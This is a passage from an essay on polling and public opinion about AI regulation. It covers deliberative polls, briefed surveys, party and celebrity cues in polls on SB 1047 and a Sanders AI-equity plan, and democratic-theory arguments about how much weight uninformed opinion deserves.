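| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The share rose in all ten of the national samples. This need not contradict the Harvard result, because AI can be useful to someone now and still become dangerous to everyone later. Among the 319 American participants in the 2025 event, which was about AI glasses, opposition to having no rules on the glasses in public also rose, from 48% to 64.5%, and opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Some of the second increase came from people who had been unsure, but opposition also rose among those with an opinion, from 63% to 76%.

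The share of participants who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to "hallucinate" rose from 38% to 55%. But only 47% could say afterwards how AI models learn, up from 40%, and just 13% knew what kind of data language models use. If a day of expert help leaves such gaps, the public is unlikely ever to have the full knowledge that some simulations assume.

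The lab also surveyed a control group of people who didn't take part, which could show whether opinions would have shifted anyway. But its results compare the two groups only before the event, so they don't establish how much of the change the deliberation caused.

### Briefed surveys on regulation

A briefed survey is cheaper because each person reads the background and arguments alone. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has used this method on AI since February 2024, when it surveyed 3,610 registered voters for *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Support ranged from 72% for making companies disclose how they trained certain AI systems to 86% for banning pornographic deepfakes made without consent. The proposal most closely related to catastrophic risk was an international agency to inspect large-scale AI projects, which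 77% supported.

The 2025 questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, briefed 1,202 adults on what AI can do and what worries people about it. It then presented a proposal to require AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, to pass tests before use. People rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, then said whether they favoured it. Each argument in favour convinced between 77% and 84% of them, and each argument against convinced between 59% and 69%. In one pair, 84% found the argument for testing convincing and 64% the argument against, so at least 48% found both convincing. Even so, 79% ended up in favour of the proposal.

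Neither survey recorded people's views before the briefing, so neither can show that the briefing changed anyone's mind. The program later put similar proposals to 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts, which allows a rough comparison. *Common Ground in the Battleground?* gives the wording, which describes each proposal in a sentence or two without arguments. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports the results as ranges across those places.

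| Proposal | Briefed voters, 2024 | Briefed adults, 2025 | Unbriefed adults, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 81% | 79% | 71–85% |
| Let the government audit such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 58–77% |
| Label deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 82–91% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 77–88% |
| Ban autonomous weapons by treaty | 81% | 74% | 69–84% |

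Unbriefed people supported most of the proposals about as strongly as briefed people had, except on audits, where the briefed figures are at or above the top of the unbriefed range. The samples and dates differ, and opinion may have moved in between, so briefing could still have changed support by several points. But support was not clearly lower among people who had just read the case against regulation, which is fairly good evidence that large majorities don't favour it only because they haven't heard that case, and that an informed public would still favour these rules.

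The same comparison doesn't show how individuals' views changed, since a briefing could win over as many people as it puts off. None of the questions measured worry about extinction.

### Who writes the briefing

Different descriptions of California's SB 1047 produced results 31 points apart, so the balance of a briefing matters a great deal. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed Maryland's 2024 material, but giving both sides the same number of arguments doesn't guarantee that the arguments are equally persuasive. In the 2025 questionnaire, the case for testing included the example of a fraud detector that wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes. The case against testing made general claims about innovation, markets and bureaucracy, and gave no comparable example of a useful product that regulation had delayed.

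A pollster could test how much the choice of a briefing's author matters by asking supporters and opponents of regulation to write rival briefings. A quarter of the sample would read the supporters' briefing, a quarter the opponents', a quarter both and a quarter neither. If support for regulation differed little between the groups, the choice of author would hardly matter.

Companies pay attention to deliberative polls because they can use the results to design products, and this affects which topics the polls cover. In November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, the lab's account, reports that academics and non-profit groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle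 medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to get approval before acting.

Outside reviewers can correct a slanted briefing more easily than they can change its subject. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build more powerful agents.

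## Whether people take their views from parties and prominent figures

Few people will read a briefing on AI policy, but many more will hear that a senator wants the public to own part of the AI companies, or that the president thinks the danger is a hoax, and will base their views partly on that. Political scientists agree that people use such cues, but disagree about whether someone who relies on them has an opinion of their own.

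### Shortcuts and followers

Arthur Lupia made the best-known case for cues in 1994. In 1988, California voters had faced five long, technical and competing ballot measures on car insurance. Lupia surveyed 339 people leaving polling places in Los Angeles County. Those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like people who knew the details. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could choose well enough by checking which measures the insurers backed.

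In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys to see what people thought before they learned where politicians stood. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, the candidates disagreed about investing Social Security money in the stock market. Lenz found that voters who learned that their candidate disagreed with them on this policy mostly kept the candidate and adopted his position. If they had judged the candidates on the policy, they should have been tempted to switch candidates instead.

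Each account can be true of some people. Lupia's driver had a goal before she heard who supported what, and the cue helped her pursue it. Someone who would take whichever side her party took had no firm opinion on the policy beforehand, though she may form one afterwards and keep it for years.

*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of views on immigration, cites a review by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, who expected cues from parties and prominent figures to work best on complex issues and on people who know little about politics. They thought it unclear how well these cues replace knowledge. AI policy is complex and most people know little about it, so cues ought to have a large effect on their views.

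### Sanders's name on a plan

Verasight tested this in June 2026 with a proposed law under which AI companies would have to hand over half of their shares to a publicly owned national fund. It told 841 randomly chosen people that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who sits with the Democrats, and told the other 849 only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it.

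The standard error of the difference, ignoring weighting, is:

√(0.64 × 0.36/841 + 0.69 × 0.31/849) = 0.023

The 5-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. But Verasight's margin of error for the whole sample is about 17% larger than it would be for a simple random sample of the same size. Increasing the standard error by the same amount reduces the gap to 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96. On its own, the result is weak evidence that the name mattered.

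A small average effect could also come from two large, opposite ones, if Sanders's name attracted Democrats and put off Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the plan when it was attributed to an unnamed senator. When Sanders was named, Republican support was 11 points lower, at 48%.

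Verasight doesn't give the other parties' figures for the Sanders version, but the totals allow an estimate. The three figures for the unnamed version average out to 69% only if Republicans were roughly half the sample. In that case, an 11-point fall among Republicans would lower the total by about 5.5 points, which is the whole difference between the versions, so everyone else's average must have been nearly the same in both. With about 400 Republicans in each half, their 11-point difference would be around 2.7 standard errors even after allowing for weighting, so it is better evidence of a cue effect than the overall difference is.

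Support among adults under 30 fell from 81% to 69%, even though they are the group one would least expect Sanders to put off. The drop may be due to chance, since the age groups are small, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the result for any one group, including Republicans.

The name also seems to have made people's feelings stronger. With it, 39% chose "strongly support" or "strongly oppose", compared with 33% without it.

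The fact that Sanders is behind a plan is useful information to a Republican. She may reasonably suspect that the fund would give the government more power over companies than the one-sentence description suggests. If she changes her answer for that reason, she is using a shortcut of the kind Lupia described. Nearly half of Republicans supported a Sanders plan to take half an industry's stock, which is harder to explain. They may dislike AI companies more than they dislike Sanders, or they may have answered without much thought, since Verasight listed no "not sure" option.

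The cue was also less clear than it looks. Sanders had published the plan before the poll, so some people who weren't told it was his probably knew anyway, which would make the measured effect too small. And Republicans who followed the news had no simple party line. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Trump White House seemed to agree with the idea. Three days later, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies while his former AI adviser, David Sacks, was warning against them.

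The effect of a party label is very hard to judge unless the same question is also asked without it. Center for American Progress' *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026) told people that "some Democrats" wanted AI companies to pay the full cost of powering their data centres. 97% of Harris voters and 42% of Trump voters supported the proposal. The label may have created much of that 55-point gap or almost none of it.

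### One bill, several descriptions

A pollster's description can act as a cue, because respondents who don't know a bill have little else to judge it by. The clearest example in AI policy is California's SB 1047, which a majority supported in the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll but not in Rosenblatt's poll a month later.

Rosenblatt's memo doesn't name a client, but The American Prospect describes the survey as the California Chamber of Commerce's poll. The Chamber promoted the result just before the final votes on the bill. The poll question warned of fines for "small startup companies", but the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model. A Chamber spokeswoman replied that the question came directly from language in the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

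The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) isn't neutral either, since it campaigns for AI regulation. In September its director, Daniel Colson, agreed on a new set of questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Later that month, USC's *State poll* (2024) reported that a survey by researchers at three universities found 57% in favour and 15% against.

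| Who wrote the description | In favour | Against | Neither | In favour among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group in favour of regulation, July | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Pollster for the Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| A supporter and a sceptic together, September | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |
| University researchers, September | 57% | 15% | 28% | 79% |

Among people who took a side, three of the four descriptions of SB 1047 produced similar results, and the exception most misrepresented who would have to comply. A voter who wants the biggest labs to test their systems but small companies left alone could sincerely have opposed the bill in August and supported it in September. The polls are good evidence that she has no opinion about SB 1047, but poor evidence that she has no opinion about regulating AI.

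The July poll supports this. After asking about the bill's contents, the AI Policy Institute asked the same people whether their representatives should vote for "the AI regulation bill". Support fell from 59% to 47%, and the share who weren't sure rose from 22% to 38%. Apparently, many people who could judge a description of the bill weren't ready to say how their representatives should vote.

Colson and Ball also tested the effect of names. In one question, they asked whether people agreed more with the supporters' arguments or the opponents'. In another, they listed who was on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large trade union. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, along with many start-ups and investors.

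| Question | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 54% | 61% | 46% |
| Agree more with supporters, after seeing the lists | 48% | 50% | 47% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both ask people to choose between two sides. With the lists, support was almost unchanged among Republicans but 11 points lower among Democrats, and the gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to 3. We would expect this if Democrats were taking a cue from Pelosi, or reacting against Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump. But the poll that used the lists showed them to everyone, and the arguments beside the names had also changed, so the names may not explain the whole change.

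The lists didn't help undecided people choose a side either. About 18% picked neither side when they saw only arguments, and 19% were unsure when they saw names. If many people had no view and would follow a prominent figure, that share should have fallen, although a list with famous people on both sides is confusing to follow.

### Arguments without a famous name

The SB 1047 polls presented arguments and names together. Battiston and colleagues measured the effect of arguments alone, in the same survey that tested what people know about chatbots. They wrote three statements about automation and AI, attributed to a fictitious politician. One was optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. They randomly assigned people to read one statement or none, and readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

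Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Battiston and colleagues estimate that the pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects are small for three paragraphs that people had to read closely, and much smaller than the differences between the SB 1047 polls. People can decide from general feeling whether politicians should act at all, so a politician's statement may not change their answers much.

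The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The politician who made it had no party. Under Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, this gives readers less reason to resist the statement. The same words from Trump or Sanders might well have persuaded fewer people and divided the parties more.

In a related experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, so most of its persuasive effect remained.

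None of the effects Battiston and colleagues found seems to have lasted. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much intervention they wanted. With a sample that size, a lasting effect of 2 or 3 points could have gone undetected, but one as large as the original would probably have shown up. The fading fits the idea that people build answers from recent thoughts. Stated intentions were also a poor guide to behavior, since almost 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject and about 3% did.

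In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked voters whether they agreed with real statements by public figures, without naming the speakers (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Of these voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI is against "the working man". Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

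The Pope's statement may have come out ahead because it demands little more than moral discernment, which is hard to object to. The test also had no version that named the speakers, so it can't show whether Republicans would have liked Hawley's words more if they had known he said them.

In an experiment in the same survey, Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked respondents whether these made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican voters disliked Republican candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI, even though Trump had just signed an order with that aim. Republican voters in Democratic states favoured such candidates.

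The institute opposes that policy, and people are bad at predicting what would change their vote. But *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, similarly reports that Republicans opposed an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, 50% to 31%. The group also opposed the attempt. If these polls are right, many Republican voters either hadn't heard their leaders' position or had heard it and disagreed.

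### Is there a party line to follow?

People can't follow a leader whose position they don't know. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked whether Trump puts innovation or safety first on AI. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Yet Trump had been calling the danger from AI a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

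In the same poll, 73% of Republicans said that they themselves put safety first. About 28% didn't, and 42% thought that Trump puts innovation first, so at least 14% of Republicans put safety first while believing that Trump puts innovation first. That is a third of those who thought he favours innovation, and the real share could be much higher. Some of those who said Trump favours safety may have assumed that a president they like agrees with them, rather than taking their view from him.

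Republicans were also less likely to approve of how Trump was handling AI (40%) than of how he was doing his job overall (77%), and 42% weren't sure about his handling of AI.

Other Republican politicians make the party's cue less clear. Raw Story relays a report that more than a dozen Republican members of Congress said they took the risks of AI seriously. The Democrats are no clearer. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, an Axios article by Rothschild (2026), describes them as "all over the map" on AI. It cites a September New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more.

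Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the parties' positions are not so blurred, because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made the political divisions on AI much clearer. That is probably true for people who follow the subject, but the September poll suggests that the divisions were still unclear to most voters nine months later.

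Even a clear party position may influence people less than experiments suggest. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a trade agreement and found that support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. But people in such experiments have just read a party's position in a sentence or two. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) used actual news coverage, which contains more information about the policy itself, and found that most people barely changed their views.

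### What a growing party gap would show

Party differences on AI seem to be growing. Axios (2026) reports that the gap between Republicans and Democrats in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026. The Washington Examiner reports that between January and July, opposition to a nearby data centre rose from 33% to 53% among Harris voters and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

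Earlier in the year, AI still divided the parties less than other subjects did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to think Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That was the smallest gap among eight subjects, and the center suggests that the parties had not yet established their positions.

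A gap between the parties can grow because their voters want different things, so a growing gap doesn't prove that people are copying politicians. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people disagreed about slowing down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. People who are equally afraid of AI can disagree about a pause because some are more afraid of China.

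A change of president can also change what a reasonable person should expect, so a shift in someone's views doesn't necessarily mean they copied anyone. A Democrat who trusted officials to supervise OpenAI in 2024 may not trust the officials Trump has appointed, and so may worry more about the same company.

Polling on data centres shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Viral Trends Report (2026) reproduces a Politico story on a poll in which 55% of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans supported a new data centre in their area, compared with 38% of his other voters and 36% of Harris voters. The gap may reflect loyalty to Trump, but Trump voters moved towards opposition over the following months, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were taking their views from him.

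The order in which people change their views would be better evidence of whether voters are following politicians than the size of the gap. If they are, the gap should open first among people who pay close attention to politics, because they hear the message first. If it opens just as quickly among people who ignore politics, the cause is more likely to be something they notice for themselves, such as electricity bills. Researchers could also apply Lenz's method to a panel survey, checking whether Republicans who learn Trump's position between two interviews move towards it.

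### An experiment to separate learning from following

Verasight's experiment suggests that a name can change people's answers but doesn't show why. A pollster could find out by describing a plan for public stakes in AI companies to three groups, using Sanders's name for one, Trump's for another and no name for the third. The pollster wouldn't have to lie, because both men have considered versions of the idea. Half of each group would read one sentence about the plan, and the other half would read a full page on who would run the fund, what shareholders would lose and what each side argues. Everyone would say whether they support the plan and what they think it would do.

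If people use names as shortcuts, those who read only one sentence should expect different things from the plan depending on the name. Reading the full page should then remove most of the name's effect on support, because readers no longer have to guess what the plan involves. If people are simply following the party or figure named, the name should affect support as much after a page as after a sentence. Asking everyone again a month later, without names, would show whether they had kept the opinion.

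The experiment would have to be large. If Sanders's name lowered Republican support by 11 points after one sentence and by 3 points after a page, the pollster would need about 1,225 Republicans in each of four groups, or 4,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that 8-point difference. That is about six times as many as Verasight seems to have had.

In a stricter test in 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope attributed opposite positions to the same leader, using issues on which Trump had at different times taken both sides. Many Republicans, especially those who knew little about politics, moved towards whichever position the question attributed to him. Someone who would support either a safety law or a ban on safety laws, depending on which one Trump favoured, has an opinion about Trump but none about AI safety. If a leader's name still affects people's answers after they have read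 a full page about a plan, the effect is harder to interpret, because a voter may understand the plan and trust one leader more than the other to carry it out.

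## How much weight uninformed opinion should have in AI policy

A legislator with a perfect measure of public opinion would still have to decide how far to follow it. Suppose a man has wanted strict rules for AI companies for years because he believes that chatbots read his thoughts. His attitude is real and steady, but it rests on a mistake, and a legislator could reasonably give it little weight. Now suppose a woman first considered whether AI could wipe out humanity when a pollster called last week, and the idea frightened her. Her view is vague and new, but she would die in such a catastrophe too, so she may be owed some say in whether anyone takes that risk.

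How real an opinion is and how much it should count are therefore separate questions, except in the extreme case where someone answers at random and there is no view to weigh.

### Reasons to give it little weight

In *The Phantom Public*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) argued that democratic theory asks the impossible of citizens. He wrote that he spent most of his time watching public affairs and still couldn't form an opinion worth having on every question, and that he had never met anyone who could. He didn't expect education to help much, since new problems appear faster than teachers can explain the old ones.

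Lippmann thought the public could only support or oppose the people who govern, and had to judge them by "coarse signs", such as which side in a dispute accepts a workable rule and which insists on its own way. Polls still have a role on this view. He thought the public could judge questions close to whether AI companies should answer to outside inspectors or police themselves, but not questions like what a safety test should contain.

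He also expected the public to notice a problem only once it had become an obvious crisis. If he was right, public opinion would be useless against a catastrophe that nobody survives. The polls are weak evidence against his view, since most Americans already say they are concerned about a disaster that hasn't happened.

The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, arguing that when a decision is high-stakes and imposed by force, competent people must make it competently. Georgetown University's *Against Democracy*, a summary of his 2016 book, compares the right to competent government with a defendant's right to a fair trial. A jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant even if he is guilty. By the same reasoning, voters who impose a licensing law they don't understand wrong the people who have to obey it.

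In an interview also titled *Against Democracy*, Brennan says many voters know so little that their votes are "almost random", and many others are biased partisans, whom he calls hooligans. He doesn't want either group deciding policy, although the hooligans' answers are stable and consistent enough that they would probably pass most tests of whether an opinion is real.

Brennan demands competence of governments, which use force, but his reason seems to apply to AI companies too. A company that builds a system which might kill everyone is making a high-stakes decision for people who never agreed to it. No one is competent to make that decision if nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

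Christopher Achen argued in a 1975 article that voters have real opinions, but he is now a prominent critic of the idea that those opinions steer government. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels (2016) argue that the usual accounts of democracy are outdated. "Ideas flow downward to the people," Achen says in Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016). He thinks voters start with loyalties and identities, which parties and interest groups use to tell them how to think.

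If people take their opinions from political leaders, a legislator who follows a poll may just be following whichever leaders reached the public first. This objection is weaker for AI polls than for most, since many Republicans disagree with Trump about AI or don't know what he thinks, but it will get stronger if the parties settle on positions. The origin of an opinion also doesn't determine its worth, since a man who opposes slavery only because his church does is still right.

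### Reasons to give it real weight

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need ordinary people to correct their biases and tell them where the problems lie. He compared ordinary people to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows how to fix it. This is a good reason to ask people about lost jobs, misleading chatbots or the data centre next door, but a much weaker reason to ask them about extinction, which no one has experienced.

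Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing best doesn't by itself entitle someone to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If one religion were true, its followers would know things that everyone else doesn't, but they still wouldn't be entitled to rule people who reasonably doubt it. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. On AI, people would have to choose among the engineers who build the systems, the researchers who warn about them and the economists who predict their effects.

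Estlund does, however, expect people's views to be at least somewhat better than chance. Otherwise, he argues, we could settle elections by tossing a coin, which would be cheaper and just as fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion tend to produce correct verdicts.

A telephone poll involves no evidence, cross-examination or discussion, so Estlund's argument supports the authority of elections and legislatures much better than that of poll results. If Converse's account fits most answers about AI, a poll would do no better than a coin flip.

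In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund that majorities boss people around too, and that doing so without knowing better is even more arrogant. A majority that has Congress close an AI lab is giving orders, but if the lab's work endangers everyone, closing it is closer to self-defence. Caplan's reply can't settle which it is, because that depends on how dangerous the work is.

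In 2013 the political theorist Hélène Landemore made the more ambitious claim, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that democracy can be expected to produce better decisions than rule by experts. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of problem-solvers with limited ability typically does better than a group of the best ones, who may all get stuck in the same place because they think alike. Critics dispute both the theorem and her use of it. The theorem also concerns people who build on each other's attempts, whereas a pollster questions each person alone, so it supports public discussion more than polling.

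### What people exposed to a risk are owed

People may be owed a say even if they have no special wisdom. A surgeon must explain the risks of an operation and get the patient's consent, even if the patient doesn't understand the technique.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal make a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They ask whether building it is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". They want the affected public to help shape the decision now, because the public may not get another chance.

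Surgery is an imperfect comparison because each patient can refuse it. If every person on Earth could veto AI research, one objector could stop a project that might cure millions of others, who also have a stake in the decision. People exposed to a risk have a claim to be told about it and to have their interests counted, but they can't each have a veto.

People outside the United States also have this claim. If AI could kill everyone, a farmer in Bolivia is as exposed as a voter in Ohio, but a poll of American adults leaves him out. A majority in that poll can tell Congress what Americans want, but Americans can't consent to the risk on his behalf.

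### Citizens choose ends and experts choose means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that most people can't learn enough social science to choose between policies, but thinks they can understand their own values and interests. He therefore proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, while legislators and experts work out how to achieve them. Holst and Molander describe the experts' part as a "filter", meant to stop policies that conflict with the evidence.

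Some questions about AI suit this division well. In the talk *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of making a chatbot that people feel is unbiased. Asking people is useful if that is the aim.

In *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017), Brennan criticizes Christiano's proposal. He compares citizens under it to a yacht owner who chooses the destination and leaves the sailing to the captain. The owner can see whether he has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but voters often can't judge a party's performance from the outcome. If they elect a party to reduce unemployment and unemployment doubles, the party may have failed, or every alternative may have been worse.

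AI safety is even harder to check. If ten years pass under strict rules without a catastrophe, the rules may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Voters who want safety could therefore reward a useless policy or repeal one that was protecting them.

Christiano answers that citizens can rely on parties, unions, the press and other groups, which employ experts and have reason to explain what those experts think. This is a larger-scale version of Lupia's argument for cues. Relying on these groups would work better for AI if more voters knew which ones shared their aims.

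### Two AI policies

"Slow down until it is safer" sounds like an end, and a computing-power threshold like a means. Such a threshold limits a law to AI models whose training took more than a set number of calculations. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and California's SB 1047 set it at 10²⁶ and added a cost threshold.

Choosing that number takes technical knowledge, so a poll on what it should be would be worthless. Suppose that every year better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take an eighth as many in three years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

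Yet choosing the threshold is partly a value judgment. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones. Engineers can estimate how many of each, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge how much extra burden on harmless projects is worth accepting to avoid missing a dangerous one.

Slowing down, meanwhile, is partly a means. Few people want slowness for its own sake. They want to survive, and they think delay would help. In a simple model, delay is worthwhile if:

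(risk without delay − risk with delay) × harm of catastrophe > cost of delay

Suppose citizens judge a catastrophe to be 1,000 times as bad as a five-year delay. Delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. These citizens should want the delay if labs would use the time to cut the risk from 5% to 4%, but with the same values they should oppose it if a more reckless country would take the lead and raise the risk to 6%. The 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down were therefore expressing both a value and a guess about what delay would do.

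Christiano could say that citizens should supply the 1,000 and experts the percentages, but the 1,000 also depends on facts. Citizens who learn that delay would hold up cures for common diseases might decide that a catastrophe is only 100 times as bad as the delay. A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would then only break even. Brennan argues more generally that people need to know about trade-offs before they can form reasonable aims.

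That is a good objection to asking people about their goals without telling them anything, but it isn't a good reason to stop asking. Experts can describe the probable downsides of delay, and citizens can then say whether they would accept them. But a question that mentions no downsides shows only which direction people prefer, and a legislator also needs to know how far they would go.

### Majorities as a mandate

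Campaigners tend to argue directly from poll percentages to policy. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of American adults want robust regulation, and that 64% think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute calls the public's preference for independent oversight "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders".

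"Mandate" is a strong word for this poll result. A politician can claim a mandate when voters have chosen a proposal after hearing opponents attack it. The institute's respondents had read a short description of terms such as "expert-level AI", and the poll didn't ask them to give anything up.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives better evidence of what the public wants, because it made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. On a separate question, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% agreed with that condition and also preferred standards to a ban. These voters seem to want labs to continue under strict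 conditions, so the poll is weak support for a ban.

Answers still depended heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative had safeguards. The AI Policy Institute itself writes that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

Critics of such polls usually object to the questions. *Polling as Propaganda*, published in March 2026 by ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, criticises a Blue Rose Research survey that tested messages for Democrats. Respondents to one question had to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF is right that we can learn little from the answers about what people want from AI policy.

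ITIF is less convincing when it dismisses another result, that 69% expect superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful, as "a science-fiction hypothetical". Several companies say they are trying to build such systems, and a law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be passed before the catastrophe happens. People who distrust polls often make an exception for results they like, and ITIF seems to do so when it says that a different figure from the same survey, with 44% optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, reflects "actual public sentiment". ITIF does accept that the public's anxieties about AI are real.

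Others object to the respondents' lack of knowledge. *Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls people "quite uninformed about AGI" and says it is unrealistic to expect every citizen to study each threat to humanity. But it points out that the public has a stake in the outcome, and recommends deliberative polls.

Policymakers also have a practical reason to pay attention to public opinion, even if they think it has no moral weight. Dreksler and colleagues call overlooking the public "a democratic blind spot" and possibly "a strategic error", because policymakers need to understand the people their decisions affect. How much attention public opinion warrants on these grounds depends on how strongly people feel, since a politician can safely ignore a view that will never change a vote, and few voters rank AI among their top issues.

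### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies are meant to give the public a say without relying on snap answers. They work much like deliberative polls, except that participants finish by making recommendations instead of answering a survey. Fortune (2023) published an early proposal for a global assembly on AI.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore criticises a July 2026 statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but not on the public. "We owe people a say," she writes. Because there may be little time, she would start by having AI companies consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots. Next would come online discussions, then national assemblies and a global one.

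Landemore acknowledges that the first step has an obvious weakness, because the companies whose conduct is in question would control the models that summarise what the public wants. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. People could correct the summary in her later stages, but only if those stages happened in time.

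Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives assemblies the narrower job of deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear. They would also set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because doing so requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. The proposal keeps Christiano's division and adds time for citizens to learn about the trade-offs.

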